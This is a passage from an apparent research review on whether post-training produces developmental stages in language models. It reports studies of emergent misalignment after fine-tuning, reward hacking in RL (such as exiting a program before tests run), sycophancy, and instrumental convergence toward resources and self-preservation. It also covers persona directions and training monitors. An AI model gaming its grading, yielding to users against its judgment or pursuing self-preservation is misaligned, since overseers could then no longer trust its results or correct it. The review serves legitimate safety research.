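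| Model | Last safe step, seed 100 | Last safe step, seed 200 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8 (93% of task) | 8 (100%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 24 (97%) | 12 (75%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | no misalignment | 28 (87%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | no misalignment | 36 (99%) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | no misalignment | 32 (100%) |

These results do poorly on the order test. Only two models became misaligned with both seeds, and in one of them the onset came at step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. The three models that became misaligned only once all did so with the same seed, which may mean that the order of the data matters. The definition of onset also makes a jump hard to locate, because even slowly growing misalignment becomes statistically significant at some step, and that step would come earlier with more test questions. The best candidate for a jump is DeepSeek-V3.1, where one run stayed level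 until step 8 and then worsened sharply.

In most of these runs, the model learned the task before it became misaligned. This order might reflect two stages, but a single growing quantity could also produce it. Suppose the log-odds start at −3 for insecure code and −9 for misaligned answers, and training raises both by the same amount. After an increase of 6, the model writes insecure code 95% of the time and gives misaligned answers about 5% of the time. After an increase of 9, it writes insecure code 99.8% of the time and gives misaligned answers 50% of the time. The task score barely rises during the last third of the change because it is already near its maximum.

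This could also explain a disagreement about early stopping. Betley and colleagues doubted that it would prevent misalignment, because their models kept getting better at the task after the split at step 40. Schreiber and Goldstein recommend it, because their models had learned 93% of the task on average by the last safe checkpoint. Both could be right, depending on how far apart the two behaviours start. Bad medical advice is much closer to the alignment test's questions than insecure code is, and models trained on it became misaligned when they had learned only about 39% of the task. Stopping early enough to avoid this always meant giving up more than a tenth of the task performance.

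Lowering the learning rate had a similar effect to stopping early. At 3% of the default rate, GPT-4o kept 97.7% of its performance on insecure code, while the gap in alignment between the insecure and secure models shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56 on a ten-point scale. So the onset does not occur at every learning rate, at least within a run of fixed length. This could be because misalignment depends on a new mechanism that needs large updates to form, or because the model drifts steadily toward misalignment and stops sooner at a lower rate.

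*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to favor gradual drift over a sudden jump. The researchers found that misalignment mostly increased logarithmically as the training loss fell. They then trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, some of which repeatedly raised and lowered the rate, to see whether any run would reach the same loss with much better alignment. None did, and the small differences between runs shrank as more test questions were added, as noise would. If the model could settle into either a narrow solution or a broad one, none of these schedules led it to the narrow one. However, the comparison seems to be mainly between finished runs, so it could miss a brief jump within a run.

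### A new structure or an existing persona

The onset of misalignment is a candidate for a developmental stage if the model forms a new mechanism at that point. If the model is only using an existing mechanism more strongly (reweighting), the onset may just mark the crossing of a threshold. Most of the evidence from model internals suggests reweighting.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder to break GPT-4o's activations on pretraining data into features. They compared how active each feature was before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. One feature, which responds to quotes from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding this "toxic persona" direction to the original model's activations made it misaligned, and subtracting it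 from the misaligned models' activations suppressed their misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar results in four open models, where steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%.

Wang and colleagues also varied the proportion of bad examples in the training data. The toxic persona feature was clearly more active with only 5% bad examples, although measured misalignment was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% for health advice and at 75% for code. These results come from separate runs with different data rather than successive points in one run, but a threshold would produce the same pattern. The method is somewhat biased towards finding that fine-tuning strengthens existing features, because its dictionary was fitted to pretraining data and has no entry for a feature that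 fine-tuning creates.

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters every 10 steps of fine-tuning, with three seeds. They measured how far each model's activations had moved along seven directions that they had found before fine-tuning, for traits such as harmlessness and power-seeking. When they analysed the movement without using those directions, five directions accounted for at least 96.9% of its variation between runs. In the Llama and Gemma models, training on ordinary mathematics problems moved the activations in the same direction as training on bad medical advice, and the main difference was that they moved less far. The direction is therefore not specific to misalignment.

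The same study trained a monitor to predict the misalignment rate from the seven movements. In 20 of 24 runs that became misaligned, the monitor raised the alarm no later than the checkpoint at which more than 6% of answers were misaligned. The alarm rarely came much earlier, because the monitor flagged only about five of the 251 safe checkpoints, a false-alarm rate of 2%. Internals and behaviour thus crossed their thresholds at nearly the same time, which satisfies half of the joint-change test. The other half is not satisfied, because there is no sign that the internals reorganised instead of moving further along a familiar direction.

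The direction of movement barely changed as the adapter's rank varied from 4 to 128. On the datasets that caused misalignment, full fine-tuning moved the models in a similar direction (cosine at least 0.91), but much faster. The movement reached its full size by step 10, the first checkpoint after the start, so any internal transition was over before the researchers could observe it. The size of the movement was also no longer a measure of how far misalignment had progressed.

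Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found that how much insecure code misaligns a model can depend on the training method. When they trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with low-rank adapters, 3.4% of its answers were misaligned and its activations moved towards a persona direction. With full fine-tuning on the same data, only 0.3% were misaligned and the activations moved slightly away from that direction. Bad medical advice, by contrast, still misaligned the model under full fine-tuning, in about 22% of answers. Their explanation is that a model can learn insecure code either as a narrow skill or by adopting a malicious persona, and that a small adapter has too little capacity to learn the narrow skill.

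The two studies used different data and models of different sizes, so they don't directly conflict. Together they suggest that the onset still occurs at a different rank and with full fine-tuning when the training data is openly harmful advice, but not reliably when it is insecure code.

Drake and Eberstadt also tested how much of the misalignment the persona direction explains. Adding the direction to a model that shared only pretraining with the original raised misalignment to 2.8%, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. Removing it from a misaligned model cut misalignment from 21% to 10%, so the direction is a cause, but about half of the misalignment remained without it. When they steered a model away from the direction throughout full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 24% to 50%, in all three seeds. The model evidently had other ways to learn the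 same behaviour, which monitoring a single persona would miss.

### Misalignment that rises with reward hacking

In the runs described so far, models learned to imitate examples that researchers chose for their faults, but in reinforcement learning a model can discover a fault for itself. Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting flaws in the grading, for instance by making a program exit before any tests run. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model knowledge of ways to cheat, then trained it on coding environments that Anthropic uses for its own models. The model's scores on all of their misalignment tests rose sharply when it learned to cheat.

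The rise passes the schedule test because no change in data or objective coincided with it. In reinforcement learning, however, the model generates its own training examples. Once hacks start to receive reward, they soon make up most of the answers that training reinforces, so the model is in effect learning from a narrow set of bad examples. Misalignment would then rise with hacking even if it had no transition of its own, and the rise could be abrupt because GRPO produces an S-curve when a rare behaviour is rewarded.

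Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the result in *Shallow Beliefs* using an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect test cases, described the available hacks in the prompt, and trained it with GRPO for 24 steps in each of five runs. Misalignment rose as hacking began. Runs that never learned to hack showed no rise, which rules out the prompts and the amount of training as causes. The curves are averages over runs, so they can't show whether misalignment jumped in any single run, or whether hacking or misalignment increased first.

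When the training prompt described hacking as acceptable, the model still learned to hack but ended up about as aligned as models that never learned to hack. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found the same, though another replication that Jose and Stastny cite found no benefit. If the effect is real, the extent of misalignment depends on what else training strengthens along with hacking, and not just on the ability to hack, which fits the persona account.

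For the order of events, the most detailed study is Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained models with GRPO on programming problems whose tests had three known loopholes. At each checkpoint they showed the model a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how it might exploit them. In the main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, the following signals crossed their thresholds in turn:

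| Signal | Training step |
|---|---|
| Judges whether a solution is correct | 27 |
| Predicts whether the tests will accept it | 47 |
| Explains how to exploit the tests | 103 |
| All three together, on solutions that hack the tests | 124 |
| Hacks in at least 25% of its own answers | 164 |
| Gives more misaligned answers to unrelated questions | about 169 |

The model's activation directions for the first three signals appeared in the same order as the signals, each a few steps earlier. Removing all three directions lowered the hacking rate by 26 percentage points and barely affected ordinary coding accuracy. This is the best evidence in this area on the joint-change test, because the intervention links a sequence of internal changes to behaviour. The five-step gap between hacking and broad misalignment is too small to support a strong conclusion.

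The exact sequence is less certain. Each signal has its own scale and threshold, so different thresholds would change the gaps between them. Beigi and colleagues report that the combined signal still comes before hacking at nearby thresholds, but they give the size of the lead, 40 steps, for only one. Part of the order is also forced, because explaining an exploit requires knowing what the tests accept. The model already showed the combined ability on about 15% of the hacked solutions when it was still solving problems honestly, and that share rose to 77%. This is a rise of about 2.9 in log-odds, which reweighting could easily produce.

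Changing the reward midway through the run reduced hacking without removing the model's ability to hack, so the drop did not mark the end of a developmental stage. When Beigi and colleagues switched to a reward without loopholes at about step 180, the hacking rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps, while the combined signal hardly moved. After 80 steps they switched back, and sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

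## The view that the recipe sets the stages

Beigi and colleagues could turn reward hacking off and on again by changing the reward. On the third view, most of post-training is similar, in that the model starts to develop differently when engineers change the data or the objective, and between those changes it mostly keeps moving in one direction.

The most direct evidence comes from *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), which follows one geometric measure from the start of pretraining to the end of RLVR.

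### Effective rank in pretraining

The measure is effective rank, the number of directions that a model's internal representations in effect use. Li and colleagues gave each checkpoint 15,000 passages of web text and recorded the last layer's activation vector at the final token of each passage. These vectors have thousands of entries, but they may vary mainly along a few directions. The eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ of their covariance matrix give the variance along each principal direction, and effective rank depends on how evenly the directions share the total:

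$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

If four directions have equal shares of the variance, the effective rank is 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, it is about 1.2. Li and colleagues also fitted a power law, $\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$, to the eigenvalues. A large $\alpha$ means the variance drops off quickly after the first few directions, so $\alpha$ normally falls when effective rank rises.

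In the OLMo-2 and Pythia models, the loss fell almost steadily during pretraining, but effective rank collapsed, then grew two- to threefold, then shrank as variance concentrated in the leading directions. These three phases appeared in models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters and in layers throughout the network, though OLMo-2 7B seems to have expanded and compressed again later.

The collapse happens while the learning rate is ramping up, so it fails the schedule test. The change from expansion to compression doesn't coincide with any switch of data or objective. It also occurs in two model families trained on different data, which is good evidence that it passes the order test.

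Behaviour changed at roughly the same times. Li and colleagues compared the Pythia models with a simple model that looks up how often the latest few words occurred together in the training data. The match improved during expansion and peaked near its end. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, then rose sharply. These are correlations, and effective rank is a poor guide to which directions matter. Keeping only the ten strongest directions in OLMo-2 7B cut its accuracy on science questions from 97% to 15.5%, while removing only those ten left it at 96.6%.

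### A toy model of the three phases

Something in ordinary training has to reverse the trend, since the data and objective stay the same. Li and colleagues reproduced the reversal in a toy model that computes features $f = \theta x$ from an input $x$, scores each possible next token with $z = Wf$, and learns by gradient descent on cross-entropy. The toy model needs two conditions: some tokens must be more frequent than others, and there must be fewer feature dimensions than tokens. Without either condition, the features only expand and level off. With both, training runs as follows:

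1. The model separates the most frequent tokens, and the main directions of $\theta$ and $W$ line up with each other.
2. It becomes more confident about the frequent tokens. The features spread out and effective rank rises.
3. It starts to separate the rare tokens. There are too few dimensions to give each token its own, so the model encodes them mostly along directions that are already strong. Variance concentrates there and effective rank falls.

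Under some simplifying assumptions, the strength $\sigma_i$ of each direction (a singular value of the feature matrix) obeys

$$\left|\frac{d\sigma_i}{dt}\right| = \eta\,|g_i|\,\sigma_i,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g_i$ measures how closely the model's current errors line up with direction $i$. Strong directions therefore tend to change fastest. This alone would not produce phases, because if $g_i$ were the same for every direction, all the shares $p_i$ would stay constant. The phases come from changes in $g_i$ as the errors shift from frequent tokens to rare ones.

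### One direction per recipe step

For post-training, Li and colleagues studied Tülu-3.1 8B, which the Allen Institute for AI built from the base model Llama-3.1 8B. They repeated the institute's SFT and DPO with the same settings to get intermediate checkpoints. Effective rank rose steadily through SFT, kept rising through DPO, and fell steadily through RLVR.

No step of the post-training recipe contains a sequence of phases like the one in pretraining. Effective rank rises during SFT and DPO and reverses only at the switch to RLVR, as the recipe view predicts. But the switch from SFT to DPO also changes both data and objective, and effective rank keeps rising through it. Li and colleagues relate the rise in DPO to its loss, which has the same form as the contrastive losses that teach vision models to tell matching images from non-matching ones. Those losses also raise effective rank.

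The toy model makes the steady rise in SFT a little puzzling. SFT still uses cross-entropy, with unequal token frequencies and the same shortage of dimensions, so a long enough run might be expected to compress eventually. Tülu's SFT may stop before then. If so, the recipe would be cutting a developmental sequence short, and the absence of phases within SFT would be weak evidence that SFT cannot have them.

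The post-training result also comes from one model and one order of recipe steps. Li and colleagues measured activations on web text, so they could have missed reorganisation that appears only in conversations. Applying RLVR directly to the base model would show whether effective rank falls because of RLVR or only because SFT and DPO had raised it.

The fall in effective rank came with a narrower range of solutions. On AMC-23, a set of competition mathematics problems, 2,400 steps of RLVR raised pass@16 but lowered pass@256, where pass@k is the share of problems that at least one of k sampled answers solves. For example, if a model solves every problem 0.5% of the time, its pass@16 is 8% and its pass@256 is 72%. If training raises the success rate to 5% on half the problems and lowers it to zero on the other half, pass@16 rises to 28% and pass@256 falls to 50%. In Li and colleagues' run,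 pass@256 declined during training, which looks more like a gradual loss than a jump at the switch.

They suggest that expansion may favour exploration and compression may limit it, but SFT can make outputs much less varied. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured branching factor, roughly the number of continuations open to a model at each point, on a story-writing task. In OLMo-2 7B, branching factor fell by 42.3% in SFT and by 20.5% in DPO. If effective rank rises during these steps in OLMo-2 as it does in Tülu, a model can use more directions internally while its outputs become less varied.

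Effective rank also depends on whether one measures activations or weights. *GRRR* (2026) computed it for weight matrices before and after 29 rounds of post-training and found almost no change with either SFT or reinforcement learning. *The Path Not Taken* (2025), however, found that SFT rotated the leading directions of the weight matrices and changed their strengths much more than RLVR did, even when both started from the same 14-billion-parameter base model and reached similar mathematics scores. The two studies may simply use different standards for a large change. Within RLVR, *ISO* (2026) checked the strengths every 10 updates for 190 updates and found them stable throughout, with no temporary reorganisation that the final weights would hide. The objective seems to influence how the weights change, but the rise and fall that Li and colleagues found in activations has no clear counterpart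 in the weights.

### Other measures that change at a switch

Other behaviour also changes mainly in one recipe step. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested whether OLMo-2 7B could recall information from its prompt. The base model failed 194 times in 400. It failed 58 times after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 after RLVR. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that differences in how Olmo 3 models choose between risky options arose in the first SFT step, and found no systematic effect of DPO or reinforcement learning.

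The recipe step with the largest effect can differ even within one model family. In OLMo-2 13B, DPO reduced the branching factor by 25.6% and SFT reduced it by 14.9%, whereas SFT had the larger effect in the 7B model. Knowing the recipe steps is therefore not enough to predict at which step a given change will happen.

Some of these changes may reflect the format of the answers. A model that has just learned to write long reasoning traces will score differently on many tests even if little else has changed. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) controls for this by testing the Olmo 3 Think checkpoints again with their reasoning suppressed.

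### How much a model yields, and on what

The broadest comparison of recipes concerns sycophancy, the tendency to give way to a user who offers an opinion but no new evidence. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining. The checkpoints came from 30 lineages, each the path from a base model to a released one.

Huang and Cai's main test uses 240 short moral accounts. In one, the narrator put peanuts in a friend's cookies because the friend is deathly allergic to nuts. Huang and Cai write the assistant's first verdict themselves, for instance that the act was wrong. The user then either says they are fairly confident the act was acceptable or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict. They also run every account with the opposite first verdict, so the test doesn't depend on which verdict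 is correct.

The amount of yielding is how much more often the model abandons its first verdict after an opposing opinion than after the neutral remark, averaged over all accounts. The item map records this effect for each account separately, because two models can yield equally often on average and still yield on quite different questions. Hermes-3 and Meta's Instruct model both start from Llama-3.1 8B, but on the peanut account an opposing opinion raised the probability of a changed verdict from 12% to 94% for Hermes-3 and from 49% to 60% for Meta's model.

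The amount rises at different points in different lineages:

- K2-Horizon 3.7B already yielded at its first available checkpoint, and showed no sustained trend over the next 52.
- Olmo 3 7B yielded much more once mid-training began. The amount rose from 0.24 at the end of general pretraining to 0.59 within 2,000 steps.
- Apertus 8B stayed low throughout pretraining, then rose from 0.10 to 0.27 in SFT.

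Yielding begins at very different points in these lineages, which would be unexpected if it were a stage that every model reaches after a certain amount of training. This supports the recipe view, though the lineages also differ in size, data and length of training. Apertus is a problem for the simplest version of the view, in which instruction data causes yielding, because its pretraining data already included instruction-style text.

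The amount of this behaviour changed less after pretraining than one might expect, given that people often blame it on preference training. Across 29 lineages, the median absolute change from base model to released model was 0.11.

### Mid-training as a blurred boundary

The jump in Olmo 3 comes before post-training begins, at least by the usual definition. But the instructions and reasoning traces in Olmo 3's mid-training data differ little in form from post-training data, though *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) notes that they lack the special tokens that post-training uses. A researcher who compared only the base model with the finished assistant would miss the jump and might conclude that the change happened gradually during pretraining.

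Only part of the jump is an increase in deference. Before mid-training, the model abandoned its first verdict 46% of the time after a neutral remark and about 70% of the time after an opposing opinion. By step 2,000, these figures were about 32% and 91%. So roughly two-fifths of the growth in the gap between them came from the model keeping its first verdict more often after a neutral remark.

Deference also stayed at about 0.33 across the switch when the user put the question and the opinion in a single message, with no earlier verdict from the assistant. The model was evidently already inclined to follow a user's opinion, and the new data may mainly have taught it how the turns of a conversation relate to each other, which made the existing tendency visible in a new format. Yielding to a bare challenge such as "Are you sure?" rose about 2,000 steps later, while the model was still in mid-training,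 so the change of data does not determine the timing of every effect.

An experiment that removed the instruction data from mid-training would be a much better test of the cause, because mid-training also adds more mathematics and code and can change the learning-rate schedule. In *Semantic Alignment of AI Models*, Ashoff and Rodu (2026) compared how OLMo-2 1B represented the meanings of several hundred word uses during three separate mid-training runs. The structure shifted while the learning rate was high and settled as the rate fell to zero. A model stops changing when its learning rate reaches zero, so the settling is an effect of the schedule and not a sign that a stage has ended.

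Mid-training doesn't produce every assistant-like trait. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measured how much a model's explanations help someone predict its behaviour. In Olmo 3, this stayed flat or fell between pretraining and the finished base model. Olmo 3's Instruct models start from the Think models' SFT checkpoint and receive a second round of SFT with the same objective but different data. In the same study, this second round made the explanations less useful for prediction.

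### When the item map forms

Huang and Cai also asked how early one can predict which items a released model will yield on. For each earlier checkpoint, they first predicted the released model's map from that checkpoint's answers without pressure. They then added the checkpoint's own map and measured how much of the remaining squared error (SSE) disappeared on items they had held out:

$$I = 1 - \frac{\text{SSE}(\text{answers without pressure} + \text{map})}{\text{SSE}(\text{answers without pressure})}$$

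A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the earlier map adds nothing. The table gives $I$ for opposing opinions. A sibling is a model trained from the same base by a different route, whether by the same developer or another.

| Released model | Base model | Own SFT checkpoint | Own DPO checkpoint | Best sibling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
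| Olmo 3 32B Instruct | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.17 |
| Tülu-3 8B | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.19 |
| Tülu-3 70B | −0.01 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.44 |

Tülu-3 8B's own DPO checkpoint removes 85% of the remaining error, while the best sibling removes only 19%. In most of these models, the map forms partly in SFT and is nearly complete after DPO, but in Olmo 3 7B Think, almost all of it forms in SFT. The low values for siblings are strong evidence that the map depends on the post-training route and not just on the base model.

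They are weaker evidence that the map forms at the switches. The DPO checkpoint is the last one before RLVR, so it would resemble the released model even if the map had changed smoothly. Huang and Cai had checkpoints within SFT for Olmo 3 7B Think, and in those the map formed over the course of SFT.

One comparison in Olmo 3 7B looks more like a boundary. The map had become fairly stable by late mid-training, when the checkpoint at step 45,000 predicted the map at the final step, 47,684, with $I = 0.90$. But the end of mid-training predicted the first available checkpoint of the next recipe step, training on long documents, with $I$ of only 0.09, so the map changed almost completely across the switch of data. However, the map was also unstable without such a switch in much of general pretraining, where neighbouring checkpoints in several model families typically predicted each other with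 $I$ between 0.01 and 0.13.

The distinction between amount and map matters for auditing. Huang and Cai tried to identify the fifth of items on which Tülu-3 70B was most sensitive to pressure. Of the items they chose using its DPO checkpoint, 90% belonged to that fifth, compared with 50% of those they chose using a sibling model. An auditor should therefore be wary of applying findings from one model to another just because they share a base.

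### Persona directions that predate the recipe

Post-training may decide where a model yields, but Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* that the internal representation of sycophancy forms earlier, during pretraining. They studied persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits, at 17 pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. The traits were evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous.

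To find a direction, they had the checkpoint continue descriptions of a character who has the trait and of one who has the opposite trait. The persona vector $v$ is the average activation in the first set of continuations minus the average in the second. They then steered a model by adding $v$ to its activations $h$ as it wrote,

$$h \leftarrow h + c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert},$$

where $\mu$ is the typical length of the model's activation vectors and $c$ sets the strength. A judge model scored how much more of the trait appeared in the answers.

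Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens. They may have formed earlier, because the method requires a model that can write coherent text. The direction for the evil trait reached nearly its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, while the one for the humorous trait had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

Directions from early checkpoints could still steer the finished Instruct model, even though the directions kept changing during pretraining. The cosine between the earliest vectors and those at the end of pretraining was only about 0.3. Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a cosine near zero, so the early and late vectors are clearly related but far from identical.

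Post-training changed how strongly the trait directions steered the model. SFT weakened steering only for the impolite trait. Steering for evil and sycophancy weakened at DPO, and RLVR added little further weakening. This is another change that coincides with a switch between recipe steps, but Moskvoretskii and colleagues had only one checkpoint from the end of each step, so steering may have weakened gradually during DPO. They also measured resistance to steering, which may differ from how often the model shows the trait without steering.

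Their results for Apertus 8B fit well with those of Huang and Cai. The sycophantic direction was present at the earliest available checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pretraining, but the model didn't yield much until the recipe brought the behaviour out at SFT. The evil direction transferred less well in Apertus. Vectors from before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the finished model, so early directions can lose much of their influence, at least for some traits.

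### Changes that do not wait for a switch

Much of the support for the recipe view comes from pipelines with few checkpoints inside each recipe step. Huang and Cai had 37 checkpoints for Olmo 3 7B Think but only four for Tülu-3 70B, including the released model. With one checkpoint per recipe step, any change will seem to come from the switch between steps. More frequent checkpoints are feasible, at least for small models. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* reports saving a 1-billion-parameter model every 1,000 steps of SFT, 500 of DPO and 200 of RLVR.

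When checkpoints are closer together, some large changes appear within a single recipe step. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tested Olmo 3 checkpoints on 76 tasks for instrumental convergence, the tendency to pursue things such as resources or self-preservation because they help with almost any goal. The behaviour appeared on 25% of tasks after SFT, 38% after DPO and 46% after 200 steps of RLVR, then fell to about 12% by the end of RLVR. The rise in early RLVR was only six tasks, which could be noise, but the later fall was 26 tasks and happened entirely within RLVR. Huang and Cai also found an exception in OLMo-2 32B, where most of the item map formed during RLVR. The sudden climbs on DELTA's programming problems, described earlier, also came hundreds of steps after the last change of reward.

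Models that skip some recipe steps are a better test, because omitting a switch should remove the changes it causes. Olmo 3's RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows how well the base model predicts the item maps of these models and of the two models that went through SFT and DPO. It covers all the kinds of pressure Huang and Cai tried. They wrote the conversations once with plain "User" and "Assistant" labels and once in the model's own chat format.

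| Olmo 3 7B model | $I$ from the base, plain labels | $I$ from the base, chat format |
|---|---|---|
| RL-Zero, mathematics | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| RL-Zero, code | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| RL-Zero, general | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| RL-Zero, mixed | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| RL-Zero, instruction following | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Instruct | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Think | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Without SFT and DPO, reinforcement learning on mathematics or code left most of the base model's map in place, which supports the recipe view more than it undermines it. But the same kind of training changed the map much more when the task was following instructions, so the name of a recipe step is a poor guide to its effects, and the data seems to matter at least as much as the algorithm here. The lower values in the chat format are a reason for some caution, though base models are also harder to test in a format they have rarely seen.

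Another objection is that the stages of pretraining also depend on data and schedules, so the contrast with post-training may be overstated. Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, found that Pythia and Olmo 3 both learn word forms, such as plurals and tenses, before their representations of word meaning settle, but at different points in training. Pythia's learning of word forms levelled off between 1 and 10 billion tokens, and Olmo 3's between 10 and 100 billion. Representations of meaning settled after about 100 billion tokens in Pythia and 2 trillion in Olmo 3.

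Those last two figures are both about a third of the way through the model's pretraining, which suggests that the length of the run influences when meaning appears to settle. Part of this may come from the measurement, because Shirin Abkenar and colleagues compared each checkpoint with the final one, and that similarity has to rise as a run approaches its end.

Phases can depend on the data without being caused by a change in it. Li and colleagues' toy model goes through its phases only if token frequencies are unequal, but those frequencies stay constant throughout training, so the reversal comes from the model's own progress. In Tülu-3.1 8B, Li and colleagues found no such reversal within SFT, DPO or RLVR.

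## Whether fine-tuning changes a model's features

One possible reason for the lack of reversals within a recipe step is that post-training barely changes the model's features. In the lazy regime, training only combines fixed features in new proportions, while in the feature-learning regime it also changes the features themselves. In simple models, this change is what lets learning stall and then speed up, so the regime affects what kind of stages post-training could have.

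### The two regimes

Let $f(x;\theta)$ be one of the model's outputs on input $x$, such as the score it gives a particular next token, and let $\theta_0$ be the starting weights. Training is lazy if, throughout the run,

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

The gradient $\nabla f$ lists how much a small change in each weight would change the output. The right-hand side is linear in the weights, but it can depend on $x$ in a complicated way.

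Suppose gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ takes a small step to reduce the loss $\ell$ on a training example $x'$. The output on another input $x$ then changes by

$$\Delta f(x) \approx -\eta\,K(x,x')\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f(x')}, \qquad K(x,x') = \nabla f(x;\theta)\cdot\nabla f(x';\theta).$$

$K$ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Researchers call it the empirical NTK when they compute it for a real network at its current weights. $K(x, x')$ is large when the outputs on $x$ and $x'$ depend on the same weights in the same way, so that an update on one example also changes the output on the other. In the lazy regime, the gradients keep their starting values, so the kernel stays fixed.

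"Feature" here means the gradient vector $\nabla f$, whereas the features that crosscoders find are directions in the activations. The two are related because the gradients depend on the activations.

In the weak sense, feature learning means that the kernel changes appreciably. In the strong sense, it means that the kernel aligns with the task, so that examples with the same label come to influence each other more. For a task with two labels, written as a vector $y$ of +1s and −1s, *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* measures alignment as

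$$\frac{y^{\top}Ky}{\lVert K\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert^2}.$$

A model's output can change nonlinearly with its weights even when the weights move in a straight line or only a short distance. In the earlier model with two weights and output $uv$, if $u$ and $v$ both grow from zero at a constant rate, the path is straight, but the output grows as the square of time. If both weights move from 0.01 to 0.04, the update is tiny, but the kernel, $u^2+v^2$, becomes 16 times larger. Conversely, a model in which only the output layer learns is exactly linear in the weights that move, however far they go, yet their path usually curves because some errors shrink faster than others. The nearly straight weight paths in RLVR are therefore not, by themselves, evidence of lazy training.

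### Plateaus and order

With a squared loss and a fixed kernel, learning splits into independent modes, which are patterns of change across the examples. The strength $a$ of each mode approaches its target $s$ according to

$$\frac{da}{dt} = \lambda(s-a),$$

where $\lambda$ is an eigenvalue of the kernel. The mode changes fastest at the very start and then slows down, so it has no plateau. In a linear network with two layers that start equally strong, a mode instead obeys

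$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a).$$

This is the same S-curve equation as for two weights, but with a general target. $2a$ replaces the fixed $\lambda$ and is the kernel of the two-weight model when $u=v$, so a mode that starts very weak has a plateau.

With $s=1$, the mode reaches half strength at $t=4.6$ if it starts from 0.0001, but at $t=1.1$ if it starts from 0.1. Starting from 0.1, there is hardly any plateau, even though the kernel still grows tenfold by the end. Pretraining may leave many useful modes partly learned, as in the second case. A smooth curve in post-training therefore doesn't show that the features stayed fixed.

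A plateau doesn't show that the model's features changed, either. The GRPO equation from earlier produces a very long plateau even though it treats the log-odds of a behaviour as a number that training can adjust directly, which amounts to a fixed kernel. Training in the lazy regime has no plateaus under squared loss, but that result doesn't carry over to success rates in reinforcement learning.

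Lazy learning also has an order, with modes of larger $\lambda$ learned first. A mode with $\lambda=1$ reaches half strength at $t=0.7$, and one with $\lambda=0.01$ at $t=69$. Studies of pretraining often plot time on a logarithmic axis, on which each mode would look like a separate S-curve. Runs from the same base model start with the same kernel, so this order would tend to recur across seeds even without stages.

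*Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that both the weights and the hidden states of the models it examines are already far from their starting values after 5,000 steps, so pretraining is not "lazy". Fine-tuning could easily be different, because it starts from weights that already do something useful.

### Prompts and kernels in a small model

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023) ran the first thorough test on language models in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter model that fills in missing words, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label.

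They first had to adapt the theory to Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, which rescales the update of each weight by the recent size of its gradient. Early in training, and with a small learning rate, Adam behaves much like a simpler rule that uses only the sign of each gradient. The corresponding kernel is

$$K(x,x') = \nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla f(x';\theta_0)\big).$$

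Unlike the ordinary kernel, this kernel is asymmetric, so training on $x'$ can affect $x$ more than training on $x$ affects $x'$. It applies only to early training. Malladi and colleagues cite concurrent work which found that no kernel describes Adam in general when batches are large.

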